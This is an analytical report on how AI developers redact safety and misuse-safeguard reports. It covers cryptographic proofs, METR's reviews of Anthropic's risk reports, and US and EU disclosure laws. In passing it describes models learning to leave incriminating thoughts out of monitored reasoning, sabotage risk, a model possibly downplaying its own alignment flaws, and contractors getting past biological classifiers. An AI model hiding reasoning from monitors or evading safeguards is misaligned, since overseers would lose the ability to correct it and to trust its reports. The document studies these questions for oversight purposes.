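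STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, a developer could meet every item while describing poor tests or drawing a bad conclusion from them. The reporting would give readers a better chance of noticing these flaws, but where the developer had replaced the evidence with an outsider's statement, readers would have to trust the outsider.

### Fingerprints and proofs

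Some technical methods let a company prove limited facts about a document or system without revealing it. The simplest uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. Changing one comma produces a completely different fingerprint. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to create a second file with the same fingerprint.

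A developer could publish the fingerprint of its full safeguard report on release day. A court or reviewer that later obtained the report could recompute the fingerprint. A match would show that the developer had not altered the text since release, for instance by deleting a warning after an attack.

Anthropic already uses this method in its public ledger of software vulnerabilities. It publishes only a fingerprint and a date for each finding until it has notified the affected software's maintainers, and it adds details as the disclosure proceeds. The date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the fingerprint. For a safeguard report, an independent body should record the date.

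Short facts need extra protection. If a company published the fingerprint of a single number, such as how many jailbreaks its testers found, anyone could compute the fingerprints of 0, 1, 2 and so on until one matched. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random string to the number before computing the fingerprint, and revealing the string later. A company could also publish fingerprints of several drafts and later reveal only the most flattering one, so it would have to identify the final version from the start. The method doesn't help readers if nobody outside the company sees the report.

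Other methods can prove which model or filter a company ran. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read or change. The company loads its encrypted model, and an auditor loads encrypted test questions. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model and the test. The system then publishes the statement in a public log. In principle, a government could use this to run secret biology questions against a company's secret classifier without either side seeing the other's material.

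The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens (word fragments) with a small, compressed model cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. They expected better hardware to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost, but at the time the secure hardware couldn't spread a large model across several graphics processors. Purely mathematical proofs, which don't require trusting a hardware maker, were far slower than the prototype.

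*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the idea to individual answers by giving the user a signed proof that a particular open-source filter ran before the answer appeared. The system detected every simulated attempt to change the filter, the answer or the proof, and slowed the different steps by 25% to 38%. If a developer had to supply such a proof for every conversation, they would find it harder to leave the filters off unnoticed, as Anthropic did with its contractor chats.

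One of the filters Jin and colleagues tested caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a harmful answer could easily come with a valid proof that the filter had run. They warn against presenting their system as proof of safety. The system also requires the filter's code to be public, which lets people practise getting past it. For a secret classifier, an outside reviewer could perhaps inspect the code and publish its fingerprint, but users would then have to trust the reviewer's judgment of how good the classifier was.

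Both systems also rely on the company that makes or runs the secure hardware (Amazon in each prototype) and on the cryptography behind its signatures. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer post-quantum standards from NIST. Signatures that must stay trustworthy for years should use those standards.

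Neither a fingerprint nor a proof of execution shows that a safeguard report's argument is sound. A report can be preserved unchanged and still omit the most likely route to a weapon, and a filter can run on every message but check for the wrong things.

Independent testers can check how hard a released model's safeguards are to break from outside, so readers don't have to take the developer's word for it. Such testing can't replace evidence about the hidden threat model, customer vetting or internal monitoring. Charnock and colleagues point out in their paper on outside access that testing after release also comes too late to prevent a bad release.

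## How public versions compared with the full record

Few people outside the AI companies have read both a full risk report and its public version. Most of their published comparisons concern Anthropic, and nearly all deal with misalignment (AI models acting against their developers' intentions) or the automation of AI research. No outside reviewer appears to have published an assessment of a complete section on misuse safeguards. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports more often than anyone else, but said in its May 2026 review that it had not examined the two sections on chemical and biological weapons.

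The comparisons still help in judging misuse reports because they show how a public version can mislead. A developer may hide a fact by removing it, or soften it by describing it in more reassuring terms than the evidence supports. The people who wrote the report may also not have known the fact, in which case the full text omits it too.

### What METR found behind the redactions

METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and October 2026. The first two covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own, such as corrupting safety research.

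| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the review | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage | Full and redacted drafts, an internal review, written answers and staff interviews | Check before publication under a nondisclosure agreement; no changes | Agreed that it was very low |
| March 2026, sabotage | Full report, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions | Veto, not used; one point reworded | Agreed that it was very low but not negligible |
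| May 2026, automated research | An internal review, survey questions and some monitoring results | Veto and redaction, neither used | Agreed that it was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal Risk Report only | Veto and redaction, neither used | Agreed, as a best guess, that it was low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) states that Anthropic wrote it as practice for obligations the company might take on later. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the redactions as relatively small. Anthropic had removed details of how it filtered data, trained its models and changed them between generations, along with the status of some internal research. METR considered the redactions justified on balance, because the details could have helped competitors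 or people seeking to misuse the models.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else had been removed. Nobody has published a similar confirmation for the May 2025 safeguard report.

Only the redactions about differences between models mattered to METR's conclusions. One concerned how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, Anthropic had used to train Claude Opus 4 than an earlier model. The public version left out the figure, but at METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a note saying it had shared an estimate with the reviewers. METR couldn't verify the estimate directly.

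METR's questions also uncovered a problem that had not been hidden by redaction. METR asked Anthropic whether training had put pressure on the reasoning the model writes before answering. Such pressure can teach a model to leave incriminating thoughts out of its reasoning, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for more detail, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

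The March 2026 report had five redacted passages, each with a footnote giving a reason. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly accepted the reasons, with small corrections. Anthropic had labelled four passages as intellectual property, but one was only commercially sensitive. It had attributed the fifth redaction to public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing the passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without greatly improving the public's understanding, although the company could have released part of one with little harm. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions.

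Other relevant information was missing even from the full report. For example, Anthropic told METR privately that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that one of its sabotage experiments had methodological problems. The model had probably performed worse in that experiment than Anthropic had reported, so it looked slightly less dangerous, but the error also made METR somewhat more suspicious of the report's other experiments. METR didn't assess whether the report should have included the information Anthropic shared privately, so its favourable verdict covers only the five redactions.

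Some of the private information also undercut a public claim. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was "sufficiently similar" to its predecessor for the earlier model's good behaviour to be reassuring. METR learned privately how scale and training had changed, and ran its own tests, which gave uncertain results. It decided that the models differed too much for the earlier one's behaviour to provide strong assurance, but classed this as a minor issue. During Anthropic's check before publication, METR reworded one point to reveal less about the changes in scale and training.

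### A survey with one answer missing

The May 2026 review shows how a public summary can mislead even without redactions. Anthropic based its argument that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't automate AI research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

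Five of the 16 employees had initially chosen an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and wrote that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But the company told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate summary was that 15 employees put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer.

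The wording of the question was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The lowest option was "less than 50%", so all 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40%, which would hardly support a "very low" risk rating. METR also criticised the framing because a table in the survey described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see".

METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the original report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without credible reports that it had automated a key field of research. Public experience can't support a misuse report in quite the same way, because people planning an attack try to avoid notice.

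### Withheld examples that changed the picture

In October 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples the company had left out of its August 2026 Risk Report. They still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

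This is the closest parallel in METR's reviews to a misuse report that hides a weak protection, although the monitoring here watches for misbehaving models rather than dangerous customers. METR could warn the public that the withheld examples made the case worse, but readers couldn't judge how much worse without seeing them.

Other companies offer less to compare. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, the published version left out details of OpenAI's answers to a list of assumptions, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato, who worked on the evaluation at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected its conclusions or tone, and that METR had not intended it as a "robust formal oversight artifact".

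### Was Anthropic's research already twice as fast?

Anthropic reported publicly in August 2026 that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

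METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out the company's doubt. The doubt mattered because a doubling in the pace of AI progress is one of the tests in Anthropic's policy for automated research. Readers of the public version would have thought the company had not met that test, when the private version showed that it might have. METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

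METR reached this view during a much larger investigation of Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reported that a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied data on staffing, computing power and unreleased models. The team didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems. According to Brinsa, it neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

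Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

METR based its conclusions about risk partly on evidence that readers couldn't see, and its assessment stated that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative." Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another qualified reader might have reached a different conclusion. Readers can rely more on a reviewer's verdict when the hidden evidence is easy to interpret, such as the number of working jailbreaks.

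The redactions covered some of the most important reasoning. METR reported finding no obvious bottleneck that would stop the research from accelerating further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and credited Anthropic for allowing the investigation.

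The main conclusion spread widely without the evidence behind it. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by Scripps News, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion was narrower because it applied to well-specified tasks.

### Parliament asks for the full text

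Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee responsible for business, innovation, science and trade, sent Anthropic a letter about METR's assessment on 27 November. He asked the company to provide the full text or explain each redaction by 4 December, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in a letter published on the committee's website that the missing information was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other AI developers. White gave this as the reason for the redactions as a whole and didn't explain each one. White also conceded that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

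Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the committee would now accept the full text in confidence, and asked for it by 11 December. Byrne recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of the public version, but argued that this did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it privately with a committee whose job was to scrutinise AI. Byrne also said Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

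Anthropic's reason for not publishing is stronger than an ordinary claim of commercial secrecy. If accelerating AI research is dangerous, describing how one company does it could increase the danger by helping others catch up. But this is mainly an argument against publication. To justify refusing a confidential reading, Anthropic would also have to argue that the committee might leak the material or couldn't protect it well enough, which White's letter doesn't do. The committee could also reduce the risk of a leak by asking to inspect the text under supervision without keeping a copy.

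Even with the full text, the committee might struggle to interpret evidence that even METR and Anthropic researchers were uncertain about. Its members could at least check whether the redactions matched the reason Anthropic gave and ask another expert for an opinion.

### Eleven months without the biological classifiers

The best-documented misuse case involved a failure that Anthropic didn't know about when it wrote its earlier reports. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where contractors rate and test answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which cited the August 2026 Risk Report.

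The cause was a software flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so these conversations never reached the systems that were supposed to review them afterwards.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admitted that many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. It thought an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them, for instance as a red-teamer. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The average was about 2,660 exchanges per person, compared with the dozens of queries that Anthropic's 2025 threat model assumed a novice would need.

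After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams
- 378 came from deliberate red-teaming exercises
- 62 came from other contractor conversations

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

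That conclusion is plausible but depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful requests, including disguised ones. The red-teaming group also deserved closer review, because Anthropic had identified red-teaming as a likely job for an attacker. If five of the group's 378 transcripts had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one-in-three chance of including any.

Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons, raising it from "very low" to "low". It acknowledged that it had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a possible source of risk in the February report. The discovery led the company to believe there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". rud.is called the change a "quiet retroactive downgrade", although Anthropic disclosed both the new rating and the reason for it.

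Publishing the full February report would not have exposed the gap, because its writers didn't know the gap existed. The same was true of the 2025 safeguard report, whose seven routes to misuse did not include a contractor on one of these platforms.

After a tip from an outsider in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed another failure involving contractors. A few of them had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the blocking biological classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and reported that nobody had taken model weights or reached customer data.

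### Claude's review of the August report

Anthropic also asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5, one of its own models, to check whether the draft August report misrepresented, omitted or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The model compared the draft with internal records and had access to Slack channels, documents and the company's codebase. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published the result in the report's chapter on misalignment.

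Claude's review acknowledged the conflict of interest in having a Claude model review an assessment of Claude models. It described the text as candid and largely faithful, but The Next Web reported three criticisms:

- one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports"
- a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data
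- Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment

The third criticism in Claude's review, and the most relevant to redaction, was that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account of the incident and that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worthwhile to address the first two in more detail, but it did not restore the incident.

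The review also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the misalignment rating. Anthropic had raised it from "very low" to "low", though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported "very low". Disclosing the disagreement helps readers see that the company wasn't confident about which rating to give.

Claude's review was not independent, because Anthropic built the model, set the task, controlled the access and decided whether to publish the answer. A model might also miss or play down problems with its own alignment. But Claude could search more internal material than Jurkovic and colleagues, who had only the report. A developer could also repeat the exercise for every draft with little effort. The criticism of the redacted incident is specific enough that an outside reviewer could check it by reading the passage and trying to write a safe summary.

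### Matching the remedy to the missing fact

The most direct remedy for a hidden fact is to publish it. When a fact is too dangerous to publish, an outsider can read it and tell the public whether it changes the conclusion, as METR did in October 2026. If it does, the outsider's warning is more useful when they specify which claim the fact weakens and by roughly how much.

Reviewers sometimes need the underlying data, not just the full report, to detect softened facts. Comparing the public and private texts could have revealed the difference over the twofold speed-up. But the misleading sentence about the survey was in both texts, and METR learned about the missing answer only through correspondence. Developers could prevent many such problems by publishing simple figures beside their summaries. Reporting that 15 of 16 employees gave a particular answer and one gave none would not have revealed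 a trade secret.

Finding an unknown fact requires someone to examine the systems or ask a question that makes staff investigate. METR's question about training pressure prompted such an investigation in 2025. To find the classifier gap, an auditor would have had to compare the number of exchanges the models handled with the number the classifiers checked, because the flag that caused the gap had also turned off the logging. Tips from outsiders can also help, as in the case of the stolen API key. Once a fault has been found, publishing it lets other developers look for the same fault, and Anthropic said this was part of its reason for disclosing the gap.

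Anthropic appears in so many of these cases partly because it has disclosed more than other developers. The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, and thezvi noted that the August report revealed alarming facts Anthropic didn't have to disclose. A count of published failures would therefore make Anthropic look worse than a company that kept its failures secret or never searched for them.

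The evidence about redactions has a similar bias. Anthropic found and disclosed the classifier gap, but a fact hidden in a misuse section may never become known unless someone outside the company reads the full version. The gap therefore doesn't show that unknown faults are more common than hidden ones. METR's favourable verdicts on the 2025 and early 2026 redactions don't settle the question for misuse either, because there was little reason for those reports to include the details of weapons and classifiers that developers most want to withhold.

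## Who decides what is redacted under American and European law

METR saw what Anthropic had redacted only because the company allowed it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have rules on what frontier developers must disclose about severe risks. None of them requires a developer to publish a complete safeguard report, and under all four the developer makes the first decision about what to leave out of the public text. The rules differ mainly on whether anyone outside the company sees the full version.

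The three state laws use nearly identical definitions. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The laws concern "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. This includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the laws also cover misuse safeguards.

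### California

SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. A system card can contain all of this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed.

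Under SB 53, a developer may redact these documents only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the removed information for five years. In 2025, Anthropic withheld its full safeguard report partly because staff were still refining some analyses. SB 53 would not permit a redaction for that reason alone.

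The law requires summaries, but its redaction rule seems to cover only text that a developer removes from a document. If a developer blacks out a failure rate, it has to explain the redaction and keep a record of the figure. It arguably has neither duty if it writes a summary that never mentions the rate. That gives developers a reason to write vaguer summaries instead of marking what they withhold.

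The law limits this by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A summary could break that rule if it called a classifier highly reliable and left out results showing the opposite. It would be harder to bring a case against a summary that said very little.

California also receives confidential filings. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. Only staff who need the information may see it, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. These filings don't have to cover safeguards against misuse by customers. SB 53 doesn't entitle the state to unredacted versions of what developers publish,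 so the attorney general would have to seek them through an investigation or lawsuit.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a suspected violation to the attorney general. This protection could matter a great deal for redactions, because such an employee may be the only person who can compare the redacted and unredacted versions and has a reason to complain.

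### New York

The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gave the state much more access. That version, preserved in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required developers to publish a redacted safety protocol and let state officials see a version with only the redactions required by federal law. Developers had to keep the full protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. They also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

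Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement for the first version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) removed the state's right to see the fuller version and the duty to keep repeatable test records. It adopted California's grounds for redaction, duty to explain and five-year retention period. The first version also banned knowingly misleading "omissions" from safety documents, but the replacement, like SB 53, mentions only statements.

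New York will receive the same kind of quarterly summary about internal use as California, though its regulator must agree to any other schedule. The regulator is a new office in the Department of Financial Services called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). The law lets DIGIT consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks. DIGIT might try to use that power to demand unredacted documents, but a developer could object that the legislature deliberately removed such a right.

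### Illinois

Illinois gives an independent auditor the right to see the full text. SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire such an auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission audits begin a year later.

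The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

The audit covers compliance with the section of the law that contains the rules on redactions and misleading statements. An auditor should therefore compare the redacted and unredacted texts to check whether each redaction was necessary and properly explained. But the law doesn't list redactions among the topics the audit report must cover. The report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. It doesn't have to assess whether the safeguards were good enough, so a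 developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

The developer then redacts the auditor's report. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These offices can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it on the usual grounds. The law also exempts any unredacted audit report that the state holds from public records requests, so its drafters evidently thought the state might obtain one, perhaps during an investigation. The developer must keep the full audit report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

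Legislators and industry representatives had doubts about the audits. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes the Senate Republican leader, John Curran, who said nothing in an earlier draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Amendments then clarified who could do the work, and the final law requires demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A representative of the trade group TechNet still worried that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". Deciding whether a redaction was necessary is one such determination, and it is especially subjective when the developer cites public safety and the auditor has no expertise in biology.

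### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Companies don't have to sign it, but regulators will presume that those who follow it comply with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Other companies have to demonstrate compliance another way.

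Signatories give the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the report describes how the company identified, analysed and reduced systemic risks. That makes it the nearest legal equivalent to a full safeguard report for misuse.

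The public has a weaker claim. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only if, and only to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out material to keep its safeguards effective or to protect sensitive commercial information, and it doesn't have to mark or explain each omission. The company first decides whether publication is necessary, though the AI Office could disagree.

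The Code also requires companies to keep records for longer. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* reports that companies must keep the documentation its transparency chapter requires for at least ten years and give it to the AI Office on request. The safety chapter sets the same minimum for detailed records of evaluations and mitigations.

According to the timetable in Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026 for new models and will extend to older ones in August 2027. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. The maximum for a first violation in New York or Illinois is $1 million.

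### The four sets of rules compared

| Question | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer publish? | Framework; summaries of risk assessments with each model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit report | Summaries of its framework and Model Reports, if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
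| What may it withhold? | What it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Same | Same | Material that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| Must it explain redactions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | Same | Same | No |
| Who outside gets the full text? | Nobody by right | Nobody by right | The auditor | The AI Office |
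| How long must it keep the material? | Five years for redacted information | Same | Same; audit reports for the model's time in use plus five years | At least ten years for detailed records |
| Who can challenge the choice? | Attorney general | Attorney general | Auditor, by reporting a violation; attorney general, in court | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act |

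None of the state laws lets a member of the public sue for these penalties. A biologist who suspects that a developer has hidden an important test result can complain to the attorney general, but can't force an investigation.

### What would happen to a table of failure rates

Suppose a developer's full safeguard report contained this invented table, showing how often its classifier missed harmful biology requests in a test:

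| Type of request | Tested | Missed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 6 | 1% |
| Disguised as academic research | 300 | 18 | 6% |
| In one less widely spoken language | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| All | 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% |

Public safety is a good reason to withhold the row about language until the developer fixes the weakness, but a poor reason to withhold the overall rate.

In California, the developer could avoid having to justify a redaction by leaving the table out of its system card and writing only that it had tested the classifier and considered the remaining risk acceptable. The law doesn't clearly require the table, and omitting it isn't a redaction. If the developer included the table but blacked out the figures, it would need a valid ground for each redaction. It could write that it had removed a breakdown of failure rates because the breakdown would show attackers where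 the classifier was weak. The state wouldn't receive the figures in either case, because the quarterly filings concern internal use.

If the developer instead claimed that its classifier worked equally well in every language, the attorney general would have a strong case that the statement was misleading, but would first need someone to disclose the 22% figure.

New York will treat the table the same way from January. Even the first version of the RAISE Act might not have let officials see it, since their right of access covered the safety protocol and the table would probably have been in the test records instead. The developer would at least have had to keep those records for years, in enough detail for someone to repeat the test.

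From 2028, an Illinois auditor would be entitled to see the figures if the developer had redacted them from a published document. If they appeared only in the internal report, the auditor would have to argue that they were reasonably necessary for the audit. This argument should be easy to make if the public summary made a claim about the classifier's reliability. The auditor could then report that the developer had no good reason to hide the 4.6% figure. The developer could redact the figure from the audit report too, but it would struggle to justify removing the auditor's objection, because the objection reveals neither a trade secret nor a weakness. The audit might come months after the model's release, and by then the 22% figure could be out of date.

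In the EU, the table would belong in the Model Report, so the AI Office should have it when the model goes on sale. The office could ask why the failure rate was so high in one language, which may matter more in a union with 24 official languages. The public summary could still omit the whole table. The office would then know about the weakness, but Europeans wouldn't necessarily learn whether the office considered the summary fair.

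### Whether anyone will compare the two texts

An authority can catch an improper redaction only if it has both the full and redacted versions, enough expert staff, and a reason to compare them. None of the four jurisdictions clearly has all three yet.

California's Office of Emergency Services has to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it has no duty to check redactions. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that in September, Newsom ordered state officials to speed up a new system for independent audits of AI models. Those auditors could help check redactions only if they get the unredacted text.

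New York is still building its capacity. DIGIT's first full-time hire, announced on 21 September, was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate enforcement unit, which was still hiring and will also handle matters such as privacy, online scams and chatbots used by children (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Money may not be the main obstacle, because large developers have to pay DIGIT's costs of running the scheme. But more staff wouldn't solve the problem unless they could also see the redacted material.

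In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. The RAISE Act already lets DIGIT send its quarterly summaries to other government bodies and exempts the summaries from public disclosure. Sharing the summaries would help smaller states learn about risks from internal use, but it wouldn't show those states what a developer had removed from its account of misuse safeguards.

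The AI Office is better placed to check a published summary, since it gets the full Model Report and can compare the two. But the Code sets duties only for the companies that sign it, so it doesn't require the office to make that comparison or to publish a correction if a summary is misleading. The office also has to protect the confidential information it receives, so it may be cautious about explaining what a company left out.

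The Illinois auditors come closest to having a legal duty to compare the texts, but they are paid by the company they audit and can't impose penalties. The law could make their work more useful by requiring them to say whether each redaction was material to the developer's conclusions, much as Anthropic's voluntary policy asks its outside reviewers to do.

No authority appears to have penalised a developer for an improper redaction under any of these rules. In New York and Illinois this is because the laws haven't taken effect. California's attorney general has been able to sue since January, but an improper redaction is hard to detect from the public text. The state's first annual reports on AI incidents and whistleblower complaints, due on 1 January 2027, will contain only anonymised, combined information and don't have to cover redactions.

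The state laws may also face a federal challenge. Spangler reported that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. StateScoop described a draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the federal testing institute. A coalition of state lawmakers opposes the bill because it would override state AI laws. CAISI could use the money to hire people able to judge a biological safeguard report. But if Congress overrode the Illinois law without giving CAISI a right to full reports, it would remove the only outside reader that any of the three state laws guarantees.

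## Nuclear Safeguards Information as a precedent

American nuclear plants also keep the details of their defences secret, but they do so under rules set by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses them. Safeguards Information is a legal category for unclassified details of how plants protect themselves and their nuclear material. In this field, "safeguards" means guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Congress created the category in 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act, and the NRC wrote the detailed rules in Part 73 of its regulations. These rules create a form of protected disclosure, where sensitive information goes to authorised readers but not to the public.

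### What qualifies as secret

Section 147, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, covers only information that "specifically identifies" a plant's detailed security measures, its procedures for tracking nuclear material, or the location of vital equipment. The NRC must also reasonably expect disclosure to do serious harm by "significantly increasing the likelihood of theft, diversion, or sabotage". It cannot use the section to withhold information merely because it is commercially valuable or embarrassing.

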